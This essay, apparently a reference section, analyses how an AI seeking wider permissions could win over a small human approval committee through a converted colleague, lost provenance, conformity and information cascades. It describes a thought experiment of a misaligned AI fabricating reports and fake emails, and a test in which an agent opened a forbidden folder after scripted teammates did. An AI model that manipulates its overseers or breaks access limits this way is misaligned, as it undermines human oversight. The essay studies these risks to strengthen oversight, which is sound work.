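Most of the experiments suggest that people don't discount a message much because an AI wrote it, so a colleague would add little just by replacing the AI's name with her own. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

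The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. The AI-label group moved almost exactly as much as people who saw no label. Around nine in ten participants believed the label they saw. When the others were left out, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.8 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and among older participants the gap was 3.1 points. So an AI label may make a message slightly less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues published the study in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, but they ran it in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

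A more recent experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), used a chatbot instead of a written message. The chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 with one, although 98% of those who saw the label remembered it. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Beliefs about authorship seem to matter just as little without a label. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), readers found AI-written health dialogues about equally credible whether they thought an AI or a human had written them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 53% of the people who had a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as the others.

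Some studies point the other way. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how people judge fallacious reasoning and found that they trusted comments more under a human label than under an AI one. A label crediting a human and an AI, in that order, led to more trust than the AI label and not significantly less than the human one. Ben might therefore trust Amara nearly as much even if she told him the system had helped her. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the effect in its title but only limited effects beyond it. The news site The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label could make false science posts more believable and correct ones less so.

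These results conflict less than they appear to, because how much people trust a text is different from how much it persuades them. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings of political content did not reliably match its effect on their opinions. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), even readers' ratings favoured AI-written relationship advice, whichever label it carried.

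Putting a human name on the AI's case is therefore probably worth a point or two at most. So a label on the system's two-page case would do little to make Ben more careful, and most of what Amara adds must come from something other than her name.

One possibility is that hearing the case from Amara keeps Ben from thinking about what the system stands to gain. The labels in these experiments identified what had written the message but didn't suggest that the writer had anything to gain, and an AI has no obvious stake in the pay of student athletes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive, while telling them it was an AI did not. The effect of such disclosures isn't settled either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that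 told users what they wanted to hear. The explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had little effect on whether they took its advice. Nobody seems to have tested a label saying that the AI is arguing for its own powers. Ben would hardly need one if he were reading the system's request, but when Amara makes the case, he may consider only whether she has a reason to mislead him.

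### One source counted twice

*Provenance* is the record of where an argument or piece of evidence came from. It can disappear without anyone hiding it. In the first week, Amara says the system showed her why the old test results were misleading. By the fourth, she has thought it over so often that she says "the old results were misleading" as her own view. Chiara, who has read the same point in a report the system helped to write, now believes two sources agree, when Amara is repeating what the system showed her.

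An overseer can become overconfident if she treats colleagues who repeat the system's analysis as independent evidence. Suppose Chiara initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the permissions are safe, or odds of 1 to 4. She also thinks a competent analysis is three times as likely to conclude "safe" when they are safe as when they aren't. The system's analysis that they are safe should then move her to odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. If she counts Amara's agreement as a second, independent analysis, she multiplies the odds by three again and reaches 69%. If Ben agrees because of what Amara told him and Chiara counts him too, she reaches 87%. But if Amara and Ben only passed on the system's analysis, she should still be at 43%.

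Amara's agreement may still be some evidence for the system's case, because she could have found a flaw and didn't. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely she was to reject a bad case. If false claims persuade her about as well as true ones, as they did the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the system would have won her over either way, and Chiara can learn almost nothing about the permissions from her agreement.

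An essay on LessWrong, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, imagines an AI that sets out to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report showing that his advice has been consistently bad. Angry constituent emails arrive, some of them synthetic. When she asks the AI for opposing evidence, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available. By then half a dozen other sources support the claim, all of which trace back to the AI.

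The essay is a thought experiment about systems far more capable than today's, and it offers no data on how often people are deceived this way. Its AI also has to influence almost everything the politician reads. A committee of three could make the same mistake with much less AI influence, because one colleague who sincerely repeats the AI's argument is enough to make a single source look like two.

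This mistake becomes easier as people's memory of the source fades. Between 86% and 93% of Hovland and Weiss's students could name an article's source straight after reading it, but only 55% to 77% could a month later. Recall was lowest for articles from distrusted sources whose position the student had not shared at the start, which is where a reminder would have been most useful. Hovland and Weiss thought that doubts could fade before people had completely forgotten the source, once it no longer came to mind when they thought about the issue. They were running another experiment to see whether a reminder would bring the doubts back. Chiara might dismiss a claim in the system's report in March, half-remember it in April as something she has read, and take Amara's version as confirmation.

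Retelling can also remove the signs of uncertainty. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed a text about artificial sweeteners from one to the next about a hundred times. Readers found the final version more credible and convincing than the original, even when the original was full of caveats, though the effect on what they intended to do was much smaller. The study involved no human retelling, and Amara's case reaches Ben after one or two steps, not a hundred. But a busy committee will often read a summary of a summary, and an AI may well have written both.

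### Access and time

A human messenger also loses some of the AI's persuasive power. The AI's lead over expert persuaders disappeared when it had to keep to human length and speed, and Amara always has those limits. She will forget some of the AI's points and muddle others, and Ben can interrupt her.

But she has far more opportunities. She can mention the permissions over lunch, drop the subject when Ben is busy and come back to it after a week in which the system has worked well. She knows which test result bothers him. As the effect of one conversation fades, she can renew it without arranging a meeting. Nobody has measured whether repetition persuades or irritates people making this kind of decision. If he doesn't use the system himself, though, its arguments may reach him only through her.

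These conversations also leave no record. The company may keep everything the system writes and check it for attempts at persuasion, but it won't have a transcript of the lunch. Zeltser's *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* describes a similar gap one step earlier. When an employee carries out an action that an AI tool recommended, the usual logs show a legitimate human decision. They rarely link the action to the conversation that led to it, if that conversation was recorded at all. Zeltser, a security executive, wants investigators to be able to see what the AI suggested. That would help with Amara, whose vote they could trace to her weeks of conversations with the system. It wouldn't help with Ben, whose record would show an approver doing his job by talking to a colleague before approving a proposal.

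### When the convert seems captured

Amara's advantages depend on Ben still regarding her as a good judge. If he decides that the system has captured her, so that she sees things its way and can no longer judge it fairly, he will think her sincere but discount what she says, as he would with the lawyer whose background predicted his speech. Her weeks of daily work with the system support that suspicion as much as they support her claim to understand it. Something like this happened to Lemoine at Google, whose closeness to LaMDA did not convince the people who could decide.

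A convert's credibility also seems to depend on how she talks about her old side. Columbia Business School's *Former Skeptics Can Be Your Best Spokespeople* (2016), a short note on Republicans who rejected their party's candidate, warns that converts lose credibility if they attack their own group too much and do better if they keep some of their original identity. The note is expert comment without figures, but it fits the research on expectations, because a former sceptic who now sounds like an enthusiast no longer surprises anyone.

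A change of mind doesn't seem to arouse suspicion by itself. Lyons and colleagues asked viewers whether Lynas had been thoughtful, whether he had gathered new information, and whether other people had manipulated him into his final opinion. The combined score was about the same for the conversion videos and the plain list of benefits.

Suspicion of capture would therefore protect a committee mainly against converts who seem captured. If Amara called the safety tests a waste of time, her colleagues would start to worry about her. If she still praised the tests, still turned down other requests and argued only that this one was safe, they probably wouldn't worry, even if she had checked no more of the evidence than in the first case. To be safe, Ben could discount the views of everyone who works closely with the system, but then the committee would lose the judgement of the people who know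 it best.

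## How a change of mind spreads through a small deciding group

At the start of the meeting, Amara supports the permissions, and Ben and Chiara oppose them. Under the unanimity rule, she needs both their votes. Ben would have to leave a majority to join one person. If he does, Chiara will be alone against two colleagues she respects. Experiments on both situations go back half a century or more, though most used groups of strangers answering an easy question with little at stake.

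### One against two

Somebody in Amara's position usually loses. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicted the verdict in 90% of some 225 cases (cited in Wilder, 1979). According to a McGraw Hill textbook chapter on group influence, one person seldom sways the whole group in a real trial. Some of that 90% must be due to the evidence, since a case that has already convinced nine jurors has a good chance of convincing the other three. But Amara's task is harder than a lone juror's in one way, because disagreement among approvers counts as a refusal, while a jury that can't agree has to keep talking.

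Minorities sometimes win, and Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux tried to find out how. In an experiment published in 1969, they showed groups of six people blue slides and asked them to name the colour aloud. Two people in each group were working for the researchers. According to study notes on tutor2u, a teaching site, the sample was 172 women and there were 36 slides.

*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reviews this experiment and the research that followed. When the two confederates called every slide green, the other four people said "green" 8.42% of the time, compared with 0.25% in groups without confederates. When the confederates said "green" for only two thirds of the slides, the figure fell to 1.25%, too close to that of the groups without confederates to count as an effect. The minority's consistency therefore seemed to matter a great deal.

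An 8% success rate is still low. Ben and Chiara face a less clear-cut question than the colour of a slide, so they should be easier to persuade, but Amara lacks the ally that each confederate had. A majority has far more influence. In a 1976 follow-up by Moscovici and Lage, participants answered "green" 10% of the time when two consistent confederates faced four participants, and 40% of the time when four faced two.

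A minority may have more influence than these public answers show. After the 1969 sessions, participants judged alone which colours between blue and green were green. Those who had heard the consistent minority called more of them green than those who had not. In the 1976 experiment, only the consistent minority had this effect, even though the majority had won many public answers. Moscovici concluded that people give in to a majority without believing it, but examine a persistent minority's claims and may come to accept them privately. If he was right, Ben could refuse on Tuesday and still be partly persuaded by Friday.

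Later work supports only part of this theory. In another experiment, Moscovici and Personnaz measured afterimages, the colours people see after looking away from a slide. People who heard a blue slide called green, supposedly a minority view, reported afterimages closer to those a green slide produces. Other researchers found the same shift when a majority made the claim. The more likely explanation is that a strange answer from anyone makes people look harder at the slide, and the original blue slide contained a good deal of green light. When Wood, Lundgren and colleagues combined the available studies in 1994, they found that minorities have more effect on private and indirect measures than on open agreement, but majorities changed private opinions too.

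Butera and colleagues also describe a 1985 experiment in which Personnaz and Guillon arranged discussions of abortion, with either three participants facing one opponent or one participant facing three. The participants later listened to a recording and reported what they had been thinking. As the discussion went on, the negative thoughts of people facing a lone opponent shifted toward the arguments, while those of people facing three opponents shifted toward their relationship with them. The approvers may therefore examine Amara's case most carefully while she is its only supporter. By the time Chiara is the only one left to convince, she may be thinking mainly about her disagreement with the others.

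A lone advocate can even improve a group's thinking. Nemeth and Wachtler asked people to find a figure hidden in complex drawings. Participants found more solutions that were both correct and new when the answers they heard came from a minority rather than a majority, whether or not the minority was right. If Amara's argument sends Ben to look at logs he would otherwise have ignored, he may find a reason to refuse approval.

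The minority in these experiments also loses its influence if people have an easy way to explain its view as a mistake. Mugny told some participants in a line-judging experiment that the task involved optical illusions, and demonstrated one with a ruler. After that, the minority had no effect on them in public or in private, while the majority affected them in both. Ben and Chiara have such an explanation if they suspect that the system has captured Amara. That explanation is harder for Chiara to believe once Ben, who has never used the system, agrees with Amara.

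### The first defection

Russell Clark, an American psychologist, studied what happens when members of a majority change sides. His experiments, published mainly in the 1990s, used the plot of *Twelve Angry Men*, the 1957 film in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit. Students read versions of the jury's discussion, and Clark varied the lone juror's arguments and the number of jurors who had joined him. Good answers to the prosecution's evidence moved students towards acquittal, and learning that other jurors had defected moved them further. The effect of defections grew with the number of defectors up to about four, then levelled off.

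Clark's students read about a jury rather than sitting on one, so nobody was watching them as they decided. In a committee of three, only one person can defect before the last holdout has to decide, whereas the effect levelled off at four defectors. But a defector like Ben also has credibility because he argues against expectation. Chiara may have discounted Amara's enthusiasm and still be impressed that the head of security was convinced.

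She would also have watched Ben change his mind. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested the effect of seeing someone else be persuaded, with an AI in Ben's role. The study recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had most of them talk by text with two AI agents at once. One agent argued for healthier eating. The other, called Yuu, was supposedly being persuaded alongside the participant. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two of the conditions it agreed in the third of five turns, and in another it remained unconvinced to the end. A control group talked to the persuading agent alone. Some participants first had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

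Participants' acceptance of the argument rose sharply in the turn when Yuu gave way, but not at the same point when Yuu held out. Among people who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, those who saw it give way changed their attitude to eating by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw it hold out. Of the people who saw Yuu give way, those who had not chatted with it first changed 0.43 points less than those who had.

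Yuu's conversion looks less impressive when compared with the control group. Before Yuu gave way, its doubts had lowered participants' acceptance below the control group's level, so part of the later jump was recovery. By the end, attitude change in the groups that saw Yuu convert did not differ significantly from that in the control group. When Yuu held out, however, attitude change was clearly lower, by 0.36 points. Sasaki and Inaba present their results as a way to make persuasion more effective, but the results are at least as useful as evidence that one visible sceptic protects the people around them.

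The measurements have weaknesses. Participants rated their acceptance at each turn only after the whole conversation had ended. The attitude measure compared how they said beforehand that they ate with how they said afterwards that they would like to eat, so the size of the change in any one group means little, although differences between groups are still informative. Yuu was also an AI they had known for a few minutes. If the result carries over to the committee, then when Ben changes sides, Chiara loses both his vote and the doubts that had been helping her resist.

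### The last holdout

The best-known experiments on people in Chiara's position are described in Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch asked groups of seven to nine male college students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People judging alone got it wrong less than 1% of the time. Asch had instructed all but one student in each group to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The 123 uninstructed students went along with the group in 36.8% of their answers on those trials, though about a quarter of them never did.

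Chiara will face two opponents, and Asch's famous error rate is too high for a group that small. Asch varied the number of people contradicting the participant. Participants erred on 3.6% of trials against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and the rate with fifteen was 31.2%.

When one other person gave the correct answers, participants' errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Errors still dropped to 9% when Asch had the dissenter choose a line that was further from the truth than the majority's. So somebody who opposes the permissions for a poor reason could still make it easier for Chiara to oppose them for a good one.

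In another variation, Asch took the ally away partway through. The partner gave correct answers for the first six trials, and 18 of the 27 participants remained completely independent while they had his support. When he then joined the majority, errors rose abruptly to about the level seen among people who had faced a unanimous majority from the start. To test whether losing a partner was enough to explain this, Asch repeated the experiment with a partner who left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Errors still rose afterwards, but less than when the partner changed sides.

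For the committee, this means that Ben's conversion could weaken Chiara's resistance more than his absence would. If he went on leave the day before the vote, she would still know that another careful person had objected. If he says he has changed his mind, she loses that support and also has to explain to herself why he no longer sees the problem. Another variation was even closer to a persuasion cascade, in which each person won over helps to win the next. Everyone in the group answered correctly at first, then the other members gradually switched to the wrong answer until the participant was alone on the sixth trial. Participants almost always held firm while anyone still agreed with them.

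One weakness of a three-person committee is that once Ben joins Amara, Chiara cannot have an ally. A dissenter in a larger group is more likely to have one, which may be part of why larger juries more often fail to agree. *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency* reports this difference between twelve-member and six-member juries in a study of 110 juries with nearly 1,000 jurors.

Replications of Asch's basic result vary widely. In 1980 Perrin and Spencer found almost no conformity in Britain, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, came much closer to Asch's result with Swiss students, who erred on 33% of trials. Paying participants for correct answers reduced this to 25%. On questions of political opinion, 38% of answers followed the group. That last figure is probably the most relevant to approvers, since they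 can't check their answer just by looking. These replications concern the basic set-up, though, and the finding about the partner who deserts comes from far fewer people.

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence that can make a person go along with a group, and psychologists still use their names for them. Under informational influence, Chiara takes her colleagues' agreement as evidence that she is mistaken. Under normative influence, she votes yes to avoid disappointing them or looking difficult. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative influence would weaken if nobody could tell whose judgement was whose, which is an argument for secret voting. By contrast, as Asch noted in a longer account of his experiments, each of his participants had to speak in public just after a group of equals had given a wrong answer.

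In interviews afterwards, some of the participants who gave in said they had decided the others were right. Some had not wanted to spoil the results. Others suspected the majority were all following the first speaker, but went along anyway. The most useful example for an approver is the group who never gave in even though they came to believe the majority was correct. They still reported what they saw because they thought that was their job. Chiara's job is to say what the safety tests show, and she can do that even if she suspects Ben and Amara know something she doesn't.

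Real juries offer some evidence that people consent to decisions they wouldn't have made alone. In *A Jury of One* (2009), Nicole Waters and Valerie Hans analysed questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors in felony trials in four parts of the United States. On more than a third of the juries, at least one juror said they would have reached a different verdict if deciding alone. Only a small minority of juries fail to agree, so many of these jurors must have gone along with a verdict they wouldn't have chosen.

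The questionnaires can't show why. A juror might have yielded to pressure or tiredness, compromised on one charge to win on another, or respected the majority's judgement while still leaning the other way. The jurors also answered after the trial, and some may have had second thoughts by then. As with the minutes of Amara's meeting, the official record looks the same in all of these cases. A unanimous verdict is supposed to mean that all twelve jurors were convinced, but some may not have been.

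### Deciding in turn

Chiara could also vote against her own evidence without any pressure, by reasoning sensibly about how the others voted. In an *information cascade*, people deciding in turn follow earlier choices and set aside their own evidence. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch worked out the theory in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

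Suppose the three approvers each review the evidence privately and then vote in order, without discussion. A review gives the right answer two times out of three. Each approver at first thinks the permissions are as likely to be safe as unsafe, and votes yes if "safe" ends up more likely. Anyone left at even odds follows their own review. A review that finds the permissions safe doubles the odds that they are safe, and one that finds them unsafe halves those odds. The table adds a fourth approver to show what happens next.

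| Approver | Own review | What the earlier votes reveal | Odds that the permissions are safe | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amara | Safe | Nothing yet | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| Ben | Safe | Amara's review said "safe" | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| Chiara | Unsafe | Both earlier reviews said "safe" | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| A fourth approver | Unsafe | The same two reviews | 2 to 1 | Yes |

Chiara votes yes although her own review pointed to refusal. Nobody has pressured her, and she has made no mistake in her reasoning. But she would have voted yes whatever her review found, so the fourth approver learns nothing from her vote. A hundred more approvers could vote yes for the same reason, and the decision would still rest on two reviews.

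If the permissions are unsafe, Amara's and Ben's reviews will both be wrong one time in nine, and Chiara will then follow them. If all three voted only on their own reviews, they would wrongly approve just one time in 27. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that a person facing even odds tosses a coin, which raises the chance of wrongly approving to two in nine.

Now suppose the system would have persuaded Amara whatever the evidence showed, but Ben and Chiara still treat her vote as the result of an honest review. The group will wrongly approve whenever Ben's review is wrong, which is one time in three. Persuading a single approver has tripled the chance of error, even though she hasn't argued with anyone. The example doesn't cover how her arguing might affect the others, or which approver the system would benefit most from persuading first.

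The example depends on how sure the approvers need to be. If wrongly approving would be much worse than wrongly refusing, they might require 90% certainty, or odds of 9 to 1. Three favourable reviews would give only 8 to 1, so reviews this weak could never justify approval and no cascade of yes votes could start. Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress, because they rest on so little evidence. If one public test, as reliable as a single review, found the permissions unsafe just before Chiara voted, her odds would fall to even and she would go back to relying on her own review.

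Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns. The first held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the second held one marked "a" and two marked "b". They picked an urn at random, and six students took turns privately seeing one ball from it and announcing a guess about which urn it was. Each correct guess earned $2. A single ball points to the right urn two times out of three, like the reviews in the table. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses leaned far enough one way to start one, and in some of them the students settled on the wrong urn.

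People follow others less readily than the theory predicts, though. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (2010) combined 13 experiments of this kind and found that people mostly stuck with their own evidence even when following the others would have paid better. On average, they went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was misleading exceeded about 2 to 1. Chiara's odds are 2 to 1, so in practice she might well refuse. This stubbornness costs laboratory participants money, but it is useful in an approver because a vote based on her own review gives the group evidence it would otherwise lose.

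Real approvers also talk, so Chiara can ask Ben what he looked at. If he says he relied on Amara, she can stop counting his vote as a separate review. She has to ask, though, because she can't learn this from his vote alone. Voting at the same moment would also prevent this kind of cascade, but it wouldn't prevent persuasion before the vote.

### When some of the reviewers are AI models

A company might add an AI model to the group as a reviewer that doesn't get tired and has no friendship with Amara to protect. But AI models influence each other too. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with seven models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, on tasks such as deciding whether a comment was sarcastic. Two models first answered separately. When they disagreed, one of them saw the other's answer and explanation next to its own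 and answered again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and scored the change from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model that saw the other's answer always switched).

Most scores between the larger models were above 0.5. The scores depended more on which model was listening than on which was arguing, and small models were often as persuasive as larger ones from the same family. The most important finding for choosing a reviewer is that, across the larger models and three tasks, those that were more consistent alone tended to be easier to sway. Google's Gemma 27B nearly always gave the same answer when asked repeatedly about the same comment, yet it scored 0.89 for susceptibility on the sarcasm task. A company that tests a model by itself and finds it perfectly consistent may therefore still be putting a reviewer on its panel that is easy to sway.

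Reminding a model of its own earlier answer could make it much harder to persuade. When Alibaba's Qwen 72B was shown its earlier answer and explanation, Meta's Llama 70B had an influence score of only 0.13 over it, compared with 0.76 without them. The same reminder made little difference to Llama. Depending on the task, between 7% and 15% of exchanges backfired, leaving the listening model more attached to its original answer.

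A model may be right to change its answer. Laustsen and colleagues found that after the exchange, accuracy improved on the hardest task, detecting sarcasm, but generally declined on the easiest. They tested compressed versions of fairly small models in a single exchange about a yes-or-no label, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems or to a long argument about safety evidence.

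In a different experiment, the security company Check Point tested what AI agents do after seeing others change course. The test concerned rule-breaking by one AI agent among scripted teammates, with no people involved. Laurmaa, a research engineer at the company, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, which ends by recommending Check Point's product for controlling AI agents.

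The agent had to write a finance report that needed a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. To obey, it had to report that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step it read messages from ten teammates, which the researchers had written in advance. Without any pressure, it opened the folder in 33% of runs. Direct arguments for opening the folder made it more likely to obey the restriction. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, and to 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs. When a teammate asked it to return a favour, the rate was 17%.

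Watching teammates change their minds had the opposite effect. In this version, they first agreed to obey the rule and later said they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. A single reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, which had its own baseline, the rate was 44% with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

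Laurmaa suggests that a reversal after initial agreement may look like new information, while an argument for breaking the rule looks like pressure. That would fit what Clark found about defectors. But the teammates who reversed also reported having opened the file, so the agent learned that opening it was possible and apparently had no bad consequences. The test can't separate the effect of learning this from the effect of the reversal. The test also used one model in one scenario, which the researchers had adjusted so that the agent would start out nearly undecided.

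The agent's own explanations didn't help identify the cause. In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, it never mentioned a teammate. In about 90% of them it opened the file without explaining why, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. If an AI reviewer on Amara's committee switched to yes after Ben did, its stated reasons might not mention Ben. People don't reliably report this kind of influence either. All the participants who gave in to Asch's majorities underestimated how often they had done so.

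## Models of the chain: whom to convince first, and how the odds change

Each of these experiments measured one link in a chain, such as how often an AI changes one person's mind or how often one person follows another. Working out how the whole chain changes the chance of approval requires a model. The simplest is a short calculation made for this reference, not a published result. Economists who study lobbying have built richer models, which also explain why a sensible person would follow a colleague and which colleague a persuader would most want to convince first.

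### The odds with a convert

Suppose all n approvers must agree to a proposal. The AI talks to each one separately and persuades each with probability p. If it persuades nobody, the proposal fails. If it persuades at least one, each approver who resisted the AI then agrees with probability q.

An approver can therefore end up agreeing in either of two ways. The AI persuades her, with probability p, or she resists it and then follows a colleague, with probability (1 − p)q. If there were always a convert to follow, all n would agree with probability (p + (1 − p)q)^n. But this includes the case in which everybody resists the AI and then follows a convert who doesn't exist, which has probability ((1 − p)q)^n. Subtracting it gives the chance of approval:

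(p + (1 − p)q)^n − ((1 − p)q)^n

The table shows the result when the AI persuades one approver in ten directly.

| Chance that a colleague follows (q) | 1 approver | 2 approvers | 3 approvers | 7 approvers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 13.6% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 17.2% | 22.2% | 28.8% |

The top row shows the usual case for multi-person approval, in which each extra person cuts the risk by a factor of ten. If approvers follow a persuaded colleague half the time, three approvers are only slightly safer than one. If they follow nine times in ten, three approvers are more than twice as likely to approve as one.

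For two approvers the formula simplifies to p² + 2p(1 − p)q. Subtracting p, the chance with a single approver, leaves p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is positive exactly when q is above one half. So two approvers are worse than one whenever a convert would win over a colleague more often than not, however persuasive the AI is. Adding a second approver means one more person has to agree, but it also gives the AI one more person it might convert. With three approvers and p at 0.1, the break-even q is slightly higher, at about 0.59. When q is 0.9, the risk keeps rising until the committee has seven members, and the committee needs 24 members to be safer than one person.

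A rule that requires only k of n approvers is weaker still. If two of the three approvers are enough, the chance of approval is 2.8% when nobody follows a convert and 27% when q is 0.9.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the AI can talk to every approver. If it can talk only to Amara, the chance of approval is p multiplied by q once for each other approver, which comes to 8.1% for three approvers when q is 0.9. In this calculation, adding approvers can increase the risk only if the AI can talk to them too, which was one of accolade's worries about adding gatekeepers.

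The formula also assumes that nobody reports the AI's attempts, although one report might end them, and that persuading one approver doesn't make the AI more likely to persuade another. It uses the same q for everyone, whoever the convert is and however many have already agreed. The experiments on defectors suggest that this is wrong, since Chiara's resistance probably weakens once Ben changes sides. The odds also depend on the messenger. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested chains of three language models, in which the first persuaded the second, which then tried to persuade the third. The middle model could strengthen or weaken the argument, and a strong persuader lost its advantage when its case passed through a weaker one. Human messengers may behave differently, but a single value of q is a simplification for them too.

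### Why a sensible colleague would follow

The formula takes q as given. In *Consensus building* (2007), the French economists Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole instead tried to work out when a colleague would follow. The term "persuasion cascade" comes from that paper. One of their examples is a child who tries to convince one parent in the hope that the other will then agree.

In their model, a sponsor wants a committee to approve a project and doesn't care whether the project is good for the members. Each member gains G if it turns out well for her and loses L if it turns out badly. If the committee refuses, nobody gains or loses anything. The members don't know at first how the project would affect them, but the sponsor has a report from which each member could learn for certain whether she would gain. Reading it takes time and effort, which the model counts as a loss of c. The sponsor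 decides who gets to read it.

A member's choice depends on x, the chance she thinks she has of gaining from approval. If she reads the report and approves only when she would gain, she can expect xG − c, which beats refusing when x is above c/G. If she approves without reading, she can expect xG − (1 − x)L, which beats refusing when x is above L/(G + L). Reading protects her from a loss she would otherwise suffer with probability 1 − x, so she won't read once x is above 1 − c/L. If G and L are both 1 and c is 0.1, the three thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

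| Chance of gaining | Name in the model | Without the report | With the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | Hard-core opponent | Refuses | Refuses without reading |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Mellow opponent | Refuses | Reads, then decides |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Moderate ally | Approves | Reads, then decides |
| Above 0.9 | Champion | Approves | Approves without reading |

Caillaud and Tirole call the people in the middle two rows moderates, because they are the only ones willing to read the report. The sponsor will keep it from a moderate ally, even though the ally would like to read it, because she will approve without it and might refuse after reading it.

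Members may also learn from each other. If a project that is good for Amara is usually good for Ben too, her approval after reading is evidence that the project is good for him. Caillaud and Tirole call this kind of agreement between members' interests *internal congruence*.

A committee has two members, Amara and Ben, who each start with a 0.4 chance of gaining from the project. Both are mellow opponents, so neither will approve unless something changes their mind. If their interests are independent, Ben learns nothing from Amara's approval. His chance of gaining stays at 0.4, so he has to read the report himself. The project passes only if it is good for both, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

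Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the project is good for both. If Amara reads the report and approves, Ben's chance of gaining rises to 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. That is above 0.5, so he will rubber-stamp the project, approving it without examining the evidence himself. The project now passes whenever it is good for Amara, which has probability 0.40. The sponsor's chance has more than doubled, although neither member starts out more favourable to the project than before.

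Ben is being reasonable when he follows Amara, since he can expect to gain 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, each time. He would do better by reading the report after she has approved a project, because he could then avoid the bad ones and expect 0.75 − 0.1, or 0.65. But the sponsor doesn't want to show it to him. Caillaud and Tirole point out that even if members could insist on a briefing, the sponsor might explain things carelessly or overload them with information.

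Amara has no reason to give Ben the report either. Once she knows the project is good for her, a second reader could only put it at risk, so on this question her interests match the sponsor's. Caillaud and Tirole add that if the report had left her unsure, she might want Ben to check it. This suggests that a completely certain colleague is the least likely to ask for a second opinion, even when acting in good faith.

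A bigger committee doesn't necessarily help. If every pair of members is as closely aligned as Amara and Ben, one reader can win over all the others, and the project passes with probability 0.40 whether the committee has two members or thirty. If interests are independent, adding a third member stops the project, because it would be good for all three with probability only 0.064 and the first reader would not expect enough benefit to justify the effort. But such a committee would also turn down every good project. Approvers in one company are likely to be closer to the first case, since they mostly want the same thing, a system that is useful and does no harm.

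### Extra vetoes and uncertainty about who has agreed

In this model, giving another person a veto can make approval more likely. Suppose Ben decides alone and puts his chance of gaining from the project at only 8%. He is a hard-core opponent who won't read the report, so the project has no chance. Then the company adds Amara, who must also agree. Her chance of gaining is 15%, and anything that would be good for Ben would also be good for her. She is willing to read the report, and 15% of the time she finds that she would gain and approves. Her approval raises Ben's chance of gaining to 8/15, or 53%, which is just enough for him to rubber-stamp the project, so adding her veto raises the chance of approval from zero to 15%.

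That example depends on picking the right pair, but Caillaud and Tirole show that adding an approver can also raise the odds when members are chosen at random. If half the possible approvers are like Ben and half are like Amara, one randomly chosen person approves 7.5% of the time. A randomly chosen pair approves 11.25% of the time, provided that each member will follow an Amara who has read the report and approved. The extra approver helps the sponsor here because she will look at evidence that her colleague won't, whereas in the formula each extra approver was another person the AI might convert with the same argument.

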